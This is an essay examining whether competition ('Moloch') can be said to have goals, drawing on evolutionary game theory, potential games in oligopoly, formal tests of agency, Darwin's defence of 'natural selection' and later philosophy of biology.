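Defectors do better than cooperators in every row, yet both do worse than they did in the row above. The average would be 3 if everyone cooperated, but it falls towards 1. Selection does raise the average when each type has a fixed fitness, which fits the way people often think of it, as a process of improvement. Here, a player's success depends on whom it meets, and as defectors spread, everyone meets more of them.

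The speed depends on how strongly payoffs affect reproduction. A review of cancer models, *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models*, multiplies the right-hand side of the equation by a selection strength, w. Halving w halves the speed, and at w = 0 the payoffs have no effect on who reproduces. A bakery whose rich owner tolerates losses might come close to that case.

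### The rats have a different problem

Alexander's island of rats is one of Wilberg's main examples, but it may not be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that rats multiply at rate 2 if they make art and at rate 3 if they don't, whatever the other rats do. If x is now the share of artists, the replicator equation gives dx/dt = −x(1 − x). Art disappears, much as cooperation did, but the average rate of multiplication is 3 − x, which rises from 2 to 3 as the artists die out.

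In the prisoner's dilemma, selection lowers the quantity it acts on, because the defectors would multiply faster if they all became cooperators. The artless rats in this version would not multiply faster if they all went back to making art. They have lost something that Alexander values but that played no part in their success. A shortage of food would complicate both calculations, since no population can keep growing on a small island. Even so, what Wilberg treats as a single process is at least two, because Carlsmith distinguishes traps like the prisoner's dilemma from contests like the rats', which put good values at a disadvantage.

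Volkov, in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, discusses the related complaint that evolutionary models of morality don't specify what they are meant to explain. Volkov responds by choosing one definite account of morality and modelling it. A model of Moloch also needs to specify what it explains. "The share of cooperators" is clear enough for firms that either do or don't pay a certain wage, but nobody has said how to measure it for a civilisation.

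### Repeated games and neighbours

The slide to defection depends on the assumption that players meet at random and only once. Suppose instead that after each round there is an 80 per cent chance of another with the same partner, so that a pair plays five rounds on average. The cooperators now play tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying their partner's last move. When two of them meet, each gets an average of 15 points, or 3 a round. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, the tit-for-tat player gets an average of 4 points and the defector gets 9. Two defectors get an average of 5 each.

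If x is the share of players using tit for tat, those players average 4 + 11x and the defectors average 5 + 4x. The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(7x − 1). If tit for tat starts at 90 per cent, it now spreads until it takes over. If it starts below one seventh, it dies out because its players meet each other too rarely. The outcome depends on the starting share, whereas in the single-round game defection won from any mixed start.

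A fixed and known number of rounds is less favourable to cooperation, because each player gains by defecting just before its partner does. The LessWrong post *Unpacking Jonah Wilberg’s Goddess of Everything Else* finds that defection then spreads from the last round to earlier ones, though very slowly. Large random changes in when players start to defect can stop or even reverse this spread. The post also considers players who deal mostly with their kin. Wilberg replied that a simpler model would do, in which a player meets its own kin with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. With the payoffs used here, and kin who always share a strategy, cooperators die out if r is below one third and take over if it is above one half. In between, cooperators and defectors coexist.

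Neighbours can have a similar effect. In a very large ring, each player plays only with the two beside it. Now and then a random player dies, and one of its neighbours fills the gap with a copy of itself. The neighbour with the higher score is slightly more likely to do so. Suppose a run of cooperators meets a run of defectors. If the cooperator at the border dies, a cooperator with 3 + 3 points competes for the gap with a defector who has 5 + 1, so the odds are even. If the defector at the border dies, a cooperator with 3 + 0 competes with a defector who has 1 + 1, which slightly favours the cooperator. The border therefore tends to move towards the defectors' side. The rule for rings in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* adds up the same scores, 9 for the cooperators against 8 for the defectors.

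One more neighbour is enough to reverse this. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* uses a method by Ohtsuki and Nowak that represents a network's effect as a correction to the payoffs. With three neighbours each, a cooperator who meets a defector effectively gets 0.75 instead of 0, and the defector gets 4.25 instead of 5. Defecting is still better against either type. But if joint cooperation gave each player 4 instead of 3, the correction would be 1.75 and cooperation would win. Whether cooperation survives depends on small details of the rules, so it can't be predicted just from knowing that players compete or that they meet neighbours.

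Cooperators' share of the whole population can rise even when their share of every group falls. Suppose one place has 900 cooperators and 100 defectors, another has the reverse, and every player leaves as many copies as its average payoff. In the first place, the cooperators grow to 2,430 and the defectors to 460. In the second, the cooperators shrink to 30 and the defectors grow to 1,260. The cooperators' share has fallen from 90 to 84 per cent in the first place and from 10 to 2 per cent in the second, but their share of the combined population has risen from 50 to 59 per cent. It won't keep rising for long unless players move and form new groups. Waite, Cannistra and Shou (2015), in *Defectors Can Create Conditions That Rescue Cooperation*, describe how defectors can help new groups form. By using up shared resources, defectors can make the population collapse, leaving small groups that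 differ more in how many cooperators they contain.

These escapes work best when players can keep the benefits of cooperation among themselves. On the lake, each filter helps all 1,000 farms equally, and no farmer can choose whose pollution to live with. A reader raised this kind of case with Wilberg, who accepted the point but thought network structure would still have some effect. The farmers would be unwise to rely on that effect when a contract enforced in court would solve the problem.

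### Is a law of selection a cause?

Wilberg answers Ngo with the replicator equation, which describes how the share of cooperators changes over time, just as another equation describes how a pendulum swings. Wilberg writes that one could argue the decline of cooperation is as literally the effect of a force as anything gravity causes. Since the same dynamics apply to animals, firms and ideas, a god seems a natural image for them, and the phrase "laws of nature" hints at a lawgiver. Wilberg does not present this last step as a logical inference.

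Nowak and colleagues also regard the mathematics of evolution as a description of biological reality, not a metaphor. But they add that infinite populations whose members are all equally likely to meet one another are idealisations. Real populations are finite, so a type with an advantage may still die out by chance.

The comparison with gravity has a weakness. Newton's law of gravitation gives the strength of the pull between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them, but the replicator equation does not give the payoffs. It follows by arithmetic from each type growing at its own rate, and it holds for anything that grows. If $900 is put in an account that pays 1 per cent a year and $100 in one that pays 5 per cent, the second account will hold about 84 per cent of the money after a century. The interest rates set by the bank explain this result, and nobody would look for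 a force that drives money out of the first account.

Wilberg's sequel, from later in December 2025, takes up Alexander's story of a Goddess of Everything Else, who turns competition towards cooperation. It represents her by a game in which joint cooperation has the highest payoff. Suppose the payoffs are 5 for joint cooperation, 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for cooperating with a defector and 0 for joint defection. Under the same law as before, the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x). This is the earlier result with the sign reversed, so cooperators take over from any mixed start.

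Ngo asked for a reason the world is one way rather than another. If one region is full of cooperators and a second is full of defectors, the replicator equation holds in both, so it cannot explain why they differ. The reason may be that people in the first region deal with the same partners for years, while people in the second meet only once. By Ngo's standard, he is right that a general law of competition is not the missing cause.

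Moloch is a better explanation if the name means only "random, single meetings with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma". Some populations are in that condition and others are not, and being in it can cause cooperation to collapse, as a drought can cause a bad harvest. But the metaphor of a god fits this condition poorly, because the condition comes and goes, and people can sometimes change it by arranging to meet again.

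Wilberg tries to keep the wider claim by treating cooperation as temporary. Alexander compares the present to the time after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when the creatures there briefly have more than they can eat. Wilberg argues that critics who point to how much people cooperate must show that this isn't just a product of spare resources. But the burden of proof belongs to anyone who predicts that cooperation will decline when the surplus runs out, and they should say what would count against the prediction. Wilberg does suggest starting by asking whether the most convincing examples of cooperation date from the age of fossil fuels. If poor societies with little to spare have cooperated just as well, surplus explains less than Alexander thought.

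The goals objection doesn't apply to the model, because its players need no wishes or plans, but this also means that they don't decide anything. That suits cancer cells but not firms, whose directors can change their strategy after a meeting. Nowak and colleagues note that one can also read the copying as learning, with people tending to imitate whoever has done well. Even then, a director who copies a successful rival's low wages has chosen to do so, and a fall in x means only that this choice became more common.

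By February 2026, Wilberg's view had moved much closer to Ngo's. Wilberg's third post on the subject treats Moloch and the Goddess as two outcomes of one system rather than as separate powers. The outcome depends on how often partners meet again, who is connected to whom, and how easily people can leave a bad partner for a better one. Wilberg's suggestions include reputation systems, independent audits and making it easier to switch partners, which are similar to the institutions Carl wanted people to invent.

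## Two competing firms: when rivals act as if they shared a goal

Neither baker wants both shops open on Sundays, but the two act as if they shared the goal of raising a single score for the street, set at 0 when both shops are closed, 2 when one is open and 3 when both are. If one baker opens while her rival stays closed, her points rise from 3 to 5, and the street's score also rises by 2. If the rival then opens too, the rival's points rise from 0 to 1, and the street's score also rises by 1. A prediction that the street will reach its highest score will therefore be correct, even though the bakers' combined points fall from 6 to 5 and then to 2.

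Game theorists call such a score a potential function, meaning a single quantity that rises whenever any one player makes a change that benefits that player. A game that has one is a potential game. These games pose a problem for the goals objection. Under Dennett's intentional stance, we judge talk of goals by how well it predicts behavior, and by that standard "Moloch wants both bakeries open" begins to look like a short and accurate forecast.

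The American economist Robert Rosenthal found functions of this kind in 1973 for congestion games, in which people choose between roads, or other things that get slower as more people use them. Suppose ten drivers are going to town. The main road takes 10 minutes however many use it, and a lane takes one minute for each car on it. With five drivers on each, their journeys take 75 minutes in total. A driver who leaves the main road for the lane cuts her own journey from 10 minutes to 6, so drivers keep switching until nine are in the lane and the total is 91 minutes.

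Rosenthal's function adds up the time each car would take if the cars joined a road one after another and each was slowed only by those already there. It comes to 65 minutes at the start and 61 after the first switch, a fall of exactly the 4 minutes the driver saved. With nine cars in the lane it is 55 and can fall no further. (Since drivers want less time, putting a minus sign in front gives a quantity that rises as they switch.) The function leaves out the delay each car causes to those already on the road, which drivers also ignore, so it can fall while the combined time rises. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the general theory of potential games in 1996.

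### A quantity that neither firm pursues

Two firms sell the same spring water, which costs them nothing to produce. Each chooses how many barrels to fill a day, q1 and q2, and every barrel sells for 120 − q1 − q2 dollars. Firm 1's profit is q1(120 − q1 − q2), which is highest when q1 is half of 120 − q2. The same goes for firm 2, so the only equilibrium is 40 barrels each. The price is then $40, and each firm makes $1,600, or $3,200 together. If they colluded and filled 30 barrels each, the price would be $60 and they would make $3,600 together. But when one firm fills 30, the other does best by filling 45, which earns it $2,025 instead of $1,800.

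Plainly the firms are not acting as if they maximised their joint profit. They act as if they maximised

F = 120(q1 + q2) − q1² − q2² − q1q2.

The terms that contain q1 are 120q1 − q1² − q1q2, which is firm 1's profit. The remaining terms don't change when firm 1 changes its output. Any move by firm 1 therefore alters F by exactly as much as it alters firm 1's profit, and the formula is symmetrical, so the same holds for firm 2. Suppose the firms start at the collusive outputs and take turns to choose whatever is best for themselves:

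| | q1 | q2 | Joint profit | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 3,600 | 4,500 |
| Firm 1 moves | 45 | 30 | 3,375 | 4,725 |
| Firm 2 moves | 45 | 37.5 | 3,094 | 4,781 |
| Firm 1 moves | 41.25 | 37.5 | 3,248 | 4,795 |
| Where it settles | 40 | 40 | 3,200 | 4,800 |

Joint profit falls, rises and falls again, while F only rises. Neither firm is aiming at 4,800, and the figure appears in neither firm's books. Each barrel a firm sells lowers the price of every barrel its rival sells by a dollar, so each firm costs the other q1q2 dollars in total. Joint profit includes both losses but F includes only one, so F equals joint profit plus q1q2.

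Whether this outcome is a trap also depends on who is counted. Buyers who would have paid more than the price keep the difference, which totals $3,200 at $40 a barrel but only $1,800 at $60. The rivalry therefore costs the firms $400 and saves their customers the equivalent of $1,400. Part of the meaning of Moloch is that competition leaves everyone worse off, but here only the two firms are worse off.

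In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?* (1994), the economist Margaret Slade asked when an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, behaves as if a single agent were maximising something. A monopolist maximises profit, and a competitive industry behaves as if an agent were maximising social welfare, although each firm in it is selfish. For the cases in between, Slade derived the conditions under which the equilibrium of the firms' game looks exactly like the solution to a single maximisation problem. She called the quantity maximised in that problem "fictitious".

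In the water market, welfare (profits plus buyers' gains) is highest at 120 barrels, where the price reaches zero. A single firm, whose potential function is its profit, would sell 60 barrels. Two firms sell 80 between them, three sell 90 and nine sell 108. As more firms enter, the maximum of the potential function moves from the single firm's most profitable output towards the output that maximizes welfare. If competition has a goal here, that goal changes with the number of competitors, mostly for the better.

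Slade also found that, except in special cases, an equilibrium that is not a maximum of the function is unstable. Suppose two firms sell incompatible games consoles. Each console sold lowers the seller's price by $1 and the rival's by $3, because players want the machine their friends have. With the top price still at $120, neither firm can gain by changing its output alone when both sell 24. But if firm 1 happens to make 25, firm 2 does best with 22.5, firm 1 then does best with 26.25, and the gap widens until firm 2 has left the market and firm 1 sells 60. The potential function is 2,880 at the equilibrium with both firms and 3,600 when either has the market to itself. One can therefore predict that a firm will disappear, but not which one, because the function is equally high whichever survives. Saying that the market "wanted" firm 2 gone would attribute to the market a result that came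 from firm 1 making one extra console.

### Contests with no such quantity

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Ann has chosen rock and Ben has chosen paper, so Ben is winning. Ann gains 2 by switching to scissors. Ben then gains 2 by switching to rock, Ann by switching to paper, Ben by switching to scissors, and Ann by going back to rock. Ben gains 2 by switching back to paper, which returns them to where they started. A potential function would have to rise with each of these six switches and still end at its original value, which is impossible. Ann and Ben therefore each have a clear goal, but there is no goal that we can attribute to the competition between them.

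Business has contests like this too. A fashion house wants its clothes to look different from a cheap imitator's, and the imitator wants them to look the same. Whatever designs the two are selling, one of them would rather change its own. The rivalry is therefore not moving towards any particular design, though people may well say that fashion demands constant novelty.

Game theory can still predict that players of rock-paper-scissors will choose each move a third of the time, since neither can do better if the other does so. One could invent a function that is highest at exactly those odds and call it their shared goal, but this would add as little as attributing desires to the lectern in Dennett's example. The function F is more useful because one can calculate it from the price formula before seeing what the firms do, and because it gives the direction of every step as well as where the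 steps end.

### Would it act differently in a different world?

Even good predictions can be a weak sign of agency, because a thing may produce the best result by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Someone who wanted to stop the water could not have chosen better, but the rock wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. One of its examples is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit, and would probably choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

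The water sellers pass this test. If firm 2 is held at 40 barrels and demand weakens so that the price becomes 100 − q1 − q2, firm 1 cuts its output from 40 to 30 once it learns of the change, and earns $900 instead of $800. If the state then took all of firm 1's revenue and paid its owners a fixed sum, and the firm stopped responding to demand, that would show it had been selling water only as a means to profit. Kenton and colleagues use experiments like these to work out which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for.

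The same method finds no third agent behind the two firms. If firm 2's output stays at 40 and only its earnings from that output change, say because of a subsidy, firm 1 has no reason to respond. Firm 1 responds to a change in firm 2's profit only when that change leads firm 2 to sell a different amount. Each firm's decision therefore serves its own profit, so the method assigns the decisions to two separate agents.

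A defender of the metaphor could reply that the pair adapts too. If demand weakens so that the price is 90 − q1 − q2, the firms move to 30 barrels each, which maximizes the new potential function. Kenton and colleagues also concede that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes and how coarse they are. A statistician who recorded only total output and the price of water might conclude that a single agent was adjusting its sales. The method can also mistakenly merge two agents that share a goal, such as a person and their robot assistant.

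A thermostat, which Dennett was willing to describe as having beliefs, fails this test by itself. If somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent. An auction might qualify in the same way if its organiser kept changing the rules to raise more money, but nobody designed the rivalry between the water sellers.

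### How much evidence a goal provides

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the yes-or-no question into one of degree. It starts from Dennett's idea and measures how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, it scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the maximum for a choice between two options. If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.19, and if it chooses at random, it scores 0. The maximum for a single option is the logarithm of 1, which is 0, so Dennett's lectern, which can only stay put, scores 0.

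MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a small simulated grid with a cliff and a target. They enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and measured a player that always played optimally for the target it had. The player's score for pursuing that target fell as the target grew, because more ways of behaving would have reached it. The claim "Moloch wants sacrifice" has the same weakness as a large target, because it fits so many outcomes that no single one is much evidence for it, whereas the prediction "the two firms will settle at 40 barrels each" could easily have been wrong.

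MacDermott and colleagues warn that a spurious goal may predict behaviour under one set of conditions and fail under another, and they suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues could expose it. F fails one such experiment, in which the owners of the two water firms swap half their shares, so that each firm's owners receive half of the joint profit. The swap doesn't change the water, the buyers or the price formula, and any pair of outputs gives the same F as before. An agent maximising F would therefore keep each firm's output at 40, but firms that served their owners would cut their combined output from 80 to 60.

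One can work out a new potential function for the new owners. But the supposed goal has changed because the firms' goals did, so anyone who wants to predict the next change will have to look at the firms again.

### When a group does form one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that a group can have a goal that none of its members has. They use a type of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action that the critic rates most highly. Neither part has the goal of getting the reward, since the critic's only goal is accuracy and the actor's is a high rating from the critic. Together, though, they choose the action with the highest expected reward, and their choice changes if the consequences of the actions change. Jørgensen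 and colleagues count a group as a collective agent if a model that replaces the group with one rational agent correctly predicts what the group does, including what it would do after somebody interfered with it.

The fact that neither water firm cares about F therefore does not settle whether the pair acts like a single agent. For a limited range of changes, such as taxes and shifts in demand, a single agent maximising the right version of F would behave exactly as the two firms do. The resemblance ends when separate players can get stuck in an outcome that is worse for both. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two players who always receive the same payoff: 2 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 0, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would get nothing. A single agent making both choices would pick option 1 for each,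 so the two players can fail to act as one agent even though they want exactly the same thing.

The water firms can get stuck in the same way. Suppose a foundation promises each of them $2,500 a day if both fill exactly 30 barrels. With the bonus included, the potential function is 7,000 at (30, 30) and still 4,800 at (40, 40). But a firm that cuts its output to 30 while the other stays at 40 gets no bonus, and its profit falls from $1,600 to $1,500. If each firm waits for the other, both may go on filling 40 barrels indefinitely. The bonus changes the consequences of the firms' actions, and a single agent would respond to that change at once, but the two rivals might not respond at all. If the managers talked to each other, they would presumably claim the money, but they would then be close to forming a cartel, which can be an agent.

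Jørgensen and colleagues show that their two players do become a single agent if each assumes, when choosing, that the other will adapt to its choice. How a group makes decisions can have a similar effect. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country voted on how much to pollute. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution and suffered from the world total. The researchers then weakened the citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent.

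When the countries followed their median voter, the one-agent model's errors were 88.6 per cent smaller than those of a forecast that assumed no change. When each country obeyed a citizen picked at random, the errors were 9.3 per cent larger. A third system, which used payments to make honest voting worthwhile, gave a 95 per cent improvement, but the one-agent model is mathematically guaranteed to fit that system. The random-dictator result is little evidence against one-person rule, since a country whose dictator was known would be easy to predict from her wishes. It does show that a group needs a stable way of turning its members' wishes into a decision before it is useful to talk about what the group wants. The five countries have no such procedure among themselves, and the simulation models their contest over pollution as a game between five agents, without testing whether they together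 make up a sixth.

### What one may infer from the function

Economists can safely use F to forecast. If the state taxes firm 1 at $30 a barrel, subtracting 30q1 from F moves the maximum to 20 barrels for firm 1 and 50 for firm 2, and the firms will produce those amounts. "Competition pushes output up to 80 barrels" is fair shorthand for this kind of calculation, and the goals objection doesn't refute it.

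The function doesn't measure whether the outcome is good, and it doesn't excuse the people who chose that outcome. If the directors of the two firms meet in secret and agree on 30 barrels each, they take $1,400 from their customers to gain $400. They can't blame competition, because they resisted its pressure to produce 80 barrels in total.

F also doesn't show who will resist a change. A person who wants something will usually work to keep it, so a reader who hears that the market "wants" 80 barrels may expect any official who tries to limit output to meet resistance. Suppose the official proposes a legal maximum of 30 barrels per firm. F would fall from 4,800 to 4,500, but each firm would make $200 a day more and might well lobby for the rule, while buyers would have a reason to fight it.

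## Natural selection described as a chooser: Darwin's defence and later tests

In 1857, before he published his theory of evolution, Charles Darwin sent the American botanist Asa Gray an outline of natural selection, the process by which inherited differences that help organisms survive and breed become more common over generations. He took the name from animal breeders, who select the fastest horses or the most striking pigeons to breed from. Gray objected that Darwin was treating natural selection as an agent. The same objection applies to sentences like "the market wants 80 barrels". According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Natural Selection*, Darwin answered that he used the term much as geologists use "denudation" for the wearing away of land, and that without it he would have to write out a formula several lines long each time.

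Other readers had the same trouble. The physician Henry Holland complained that natural selection might be a necessity, an accident, an instinct or an act of will, depending on the passage. By June 1860 Darwin had admitted to the geologist Charles Lyell that the term was probably a bad choice, though he thought changing it would only add to the confusion.

Darwin's public reply first appears in the third edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1861), as the comparison of editions at Darwin Online shows. He concedes that natural selection, taken literally, is a "misnomer", which he changed to "false term" in the fifth edition of 1869. But he points out that chemists speak of the "elective affinities" of the elements, though an acid doesn't strictly elect the base it combines with. Critics said that he made natural selection "an active power or Deity", and he replies that nobody objects when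 a writer describes gravity as "ruling" the planets. He uses "Nature" to mean only the combined action and product of many natural laws. He expects readers to forget such "superficial objections" with a little familiarity.

Darwin is right that a writer can describe gravity as "ruling" the planets without meaning that it is an agent. But his comparison is a weaker guide to how readers will understand "selection". An eye looks made for a purpose in a way that a planet's orbit doesn't, and people had long explained eyes by a designer. A word that suggests choosing is therefore more likely to mislead readers in biology than in astronomy.

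Five years later, in a letter of 2 July 1866, Alfred Russel Wallace told Darwin that intelligent people still failed to see that natural selection works by itself. Wallace had discovered natural selection independently, so he was not disputing the theory. He cited two recent critics, one of them the French philosopher Paul Janet, who thought Darwin had overlooked the need for an intelligent chooser. Wallace blamed the term "natural selection", the constant comparison with breeders, and Darwin's habit of personifying Nature. He proposed replacing the term with the philosopher Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest".

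Darwin liked Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" but replied to Wallace that it could not serve as a noun governing a verb. One can write that natural selection preserves a variation, but hardly that survival of the fittest preserves it. Yet Wallace wanted to stop using natural selection as the subject of such verbs. From the fifth edition of the *Origin* on, Darwin used both phrases. "Survival of the fittest" did not imply a chooser, but readers misunderstood it too. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest*, James Martineau soon took it to mean the survival of the better, and many people have since taken it to mean the survival of the strongest.

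Janet's objection returned in 2010, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that only something with a mind could select *for* one trait, such as a heart's pumping, rather than another that always accompanies it, such as its thumping. The blog post *Another historian criticises FAPP* (2010) reports the historian Bob Richards's reply that the two critics then have no right to speak of "constraints on" selection, because that notion is just as intentional. A more direct answer is that a silent heart that pumped would keep an animal alive, while a thumping heart that didn't pump would not. This difference affects which animals leave offspring whether or not anybody notices it.

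### The good of the species

One of the phrases Wallace complained about was Nature "seeking only the good of the species". The editors of Darwin's letters point out that Darwin did not write this in the *Origin*, where natural selection works for the good of each being. Even in a letter warning against the image, Wallace misremembered whose good Darwin had said Nature works for.

The slip matters because the two ideas lead to different predictions. If Nature looked after species, foxes might limit their litters to avoid running out of rabbits, and some mid-twentieth-century biologists did expect such restraint in animals. Suppose that 99 foxes in every 100 show restraint and leave two surviving cubs each, while the hundredth leaves three. If cubs take after their parents, the ratio of unrestrained to restrained foxes grows by half each generation, and the unrestrained foxes are in the majority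 by the twelfth, even though their descendants may then all go hungry. Restraint can spread under special conditions, for instance if foxes live in small groups and groups that overhunt die out fast enough, but it then spreads because of those conditions rather than because it is good for the species.

It is harder to show that personification caused the mistake. Someone could make the same mistake without picturing a caring Nature, just by forgetting to ask which foxes leave more cubs.

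### Okasha's two kinds of agent talk

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha proposes a way to keep the useful part of this language. He distinguishes between treating an evolved organism as an agent and treating selection itself as one, as people do when they say that Mother Nature chose a design. In a review of the book, Robert Wilson illustrates the first with a biologist who says that a cactus, though it has no mind, wants to survive and grows spines as a strategy for keeping animals from eating it.

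In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) defends calling an organism an agent only if it has unity of purpose. Its traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness, meaning its success in surviving and reproducing. A biologist can say what a single trait is for without mentioning an agent. But only the whole animal can want something or try to get it, so calling the animal an agent adds the claim that its traits work together.

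An animal's traits don't always serve a single purpose. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry genes on the X chromosome that stop them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. These males make far less usable sperm, which is bad for the fly, but the remaining sperm all carry the X, so the genes can spread. A parasite can also make an animal behave in ways that serve the parasite instead of the animal. The liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, and the fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle.

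Wilson finds the condition less decisive than Okasha does. People with conflicting wishes are still agents, and one could always insist that a plant has "decided" to put up with genes that make it sterile as a male. Okasha allows for minor conflicts, so the condition is best taken as a matter of degree. Meeting it also doesn't make an organism a literal agent. DiFrisco and Gawne (2024), in *Biological agency*, argue that current biology doesn't support the stronger view that all organisms have a capacity for self-determined, goal-directed activity that neither natural selection nor bodily mechanisms can explain. Okasha can agree with them and still describe the cactus as if it had a goal.

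According to Walter Veit's *Agential thinking* (2021), Okasha objects to the image of Mother Nature because it reinforces a common misconception, that selection is a directed process leading to ever higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms. His objection isn't simply that selection has no beliefs or desires, since a cactus has none either. Biologists have built models in which selection does maximise fitness, but Okasha finds that these rely on restrictive assumptions that don't always hold. The assumptions fail, for example, in the population of cooperators and defectors, where the average payoff falls as selection proceeds, so the outcome differs from what someone choosing strategies for the population's benefit would have chosen.

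### Firms and the competition between them

In business, Okasha's distinction allows "the bakery chain wants to open on Sundays" but counts against "competition wants the bakeries open". Veit notes that economists already treat firms as agents on much the same condition, roughly that conflict among their parts stays low. Suppose a firm pays its salespeople $50 for every contract they sign, even those that lose the firm $200. An analyst who treats the firm as one agent pursuing profit will be as puzzled by the loss-making contracts as a biologist is by the ant, and she needs to look at the salespeople's pay to explain them.

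A firm is a better candidate for agency than a cactus, though. Okasha says that a worker honeybee that eats other workers' eggs doesn't really want anything, and that its "goal" is only the evolutionary function of its behaviour. A firm's directors do have goals. They may adopt one that does nothing for the firm's survival, such as keeping a village shop open at a loss, and they can drop it a week later. Firms also have no close equivalent of reproduction. They merge, hire each other's staff and copy each other's products, so a practice can spread through an industry without any firm dying or leaving descendants.

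The largest gap in the comparison is that nobody does the selecting in nature, while in markets buyers do. Darwin called "selection" a misnomer when taken literally, but the word is literally correct for a supermarket that gives its bread contract to the cheapest bakery every year. Like Darwin's pigeon fancier, the supermarket's managers look over the candidates, apply a standard and could apply a different one. If the bread gets worse, saying "competition selected for cheap bread" leaves out the managers who chose the bakery.

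### Darwinian paranoia

Some critics also distrust talk of organisms and genes as agents. Richard Francis wrote of "Darwinian paranoia" in a 2004 book, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith used the phrase in 2009 for the tendency to explain every outcome of evolution by reasons, plots and strategies. In a passage that Veit quotes, Godfrey-Smith argues that an agenda makes sense of things in a way that a list of causes does not, so people who are used to agendas become reluctant to accept explanations without them. They may replace one agenda with another without asking whether any exists. Someone with this habit would look for the purpose of the heart's thump, which is only a by-product of pumping.

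In a passage quoted in the blog post *Reply to Peter Godfrey-Smith on selfish memes* (2013), Godfrey-Smith also says that people are especially drawn to two kinds of story about agents. In one, a benevolent and often very large agent, such as a god or the living Earth, arranges everything for the best. In the other, small hidden agents, such as demons or selfish genes, work against us. Moloch is large like the first kind of agent and hostile like the second, which may be part of his appeal.

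The biologist Andy Gardner (2019) defends agent talk as an aid to thought. He points out that logical problems that stump most people become easy when restated in terms of agents with goals. Biologists who can think this way are therefore more likely to notice patterns than if they had to work only with gene frequencies. Dennett, in a 2011 review, called Godfrey-Smith's book the best in the philosophy of biology he had read in a long time. But he had expected it to include "a parade of Bad Examples" of biologists led astray by agent talk, and he found none.

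Veit tries to supply some. One concerns a bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, grown in beakers of broth. Some mutants produce a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where they get more oxygen. Cells that make no glue then arise and live in the mat. Biologists call these cells cheats, and the mat falls apart as they multiply. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr proposed in 2010 that cheats, which can detach, might act as seeds for new mats. In a later experiment, groups whose life cycle included the cheats achieved higher fitness than groups whose life cycle purged them, although the name "cheats" suggests that a group would do best to get rid of them. The biologist Corina Tarnita has since recommended the neutral terms "producers" and "non-producers".

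This is a real error about what the cells can do for a group, but it is weaker evidence against the language. Rainey and Kerr used the word "cheats" themselves and still thought of the idea. Veit also admits that the fault may lie in casting these particular cells as cheats rather than in thinking of cells as agents at all. The example is still a reason to be careful with the word "defector", which makes a harmful role in one setting sound like a fixed character.

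### A god without a mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, took the opposite approach to Wallace's. In *An Alien God* (2007), he describes evolution as a god, but one so strange that readers should stop expecting it to behave like a person.

Yudkowsky begins with foxes that seem designed to catch rabbits and rabbits that seem designed to escape them. A designer who made both would be like an engineer who built a toaster with one part to send electricity to the coils and another to block it. The conflict makes sense because each breeding population has its own "evolution". Fox genes become more or less common among foxes, and rabbit genes among rabbits. No "Evolution Fairy" decides what would be a good idea. He thinks many people who would deny believing in the fairy still ask which genes would be "helpful" without asking what they help to do. He quotes the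 biologist George Williams, who observed that many non-biologists think rattlesnakes grow rattles for the benefit of people.

Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth wears out. Selection does not favour a painless death, because it would not change how many offspring elephants have. The human retina is built backwards, with its nerves in front of the cells that detect light. It stays that way because no single mutation could turn it round, and a half-turned retina would leave its owner blind. Yudkowsky concludes that if evolution were a god, it would be Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

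The image does help readers avoid some mistakes, since nobody would expect Azathoth to arrange gentle deaths or plan ahead. But Yudkowsky gets these corrections from his account of how genes spread, and a reader who understands that account doesn't need Azathoth to make them. He also says that a theory's strength lies in what it rules out, and that someone who can explain any outcome equally well knows nothing. By that standard the account of genes is a good theory, because it rules out a rattlesnake's rattle that evolved to protect hikers, while the idea of a mindless god whose ways are alien to us rules out very little.

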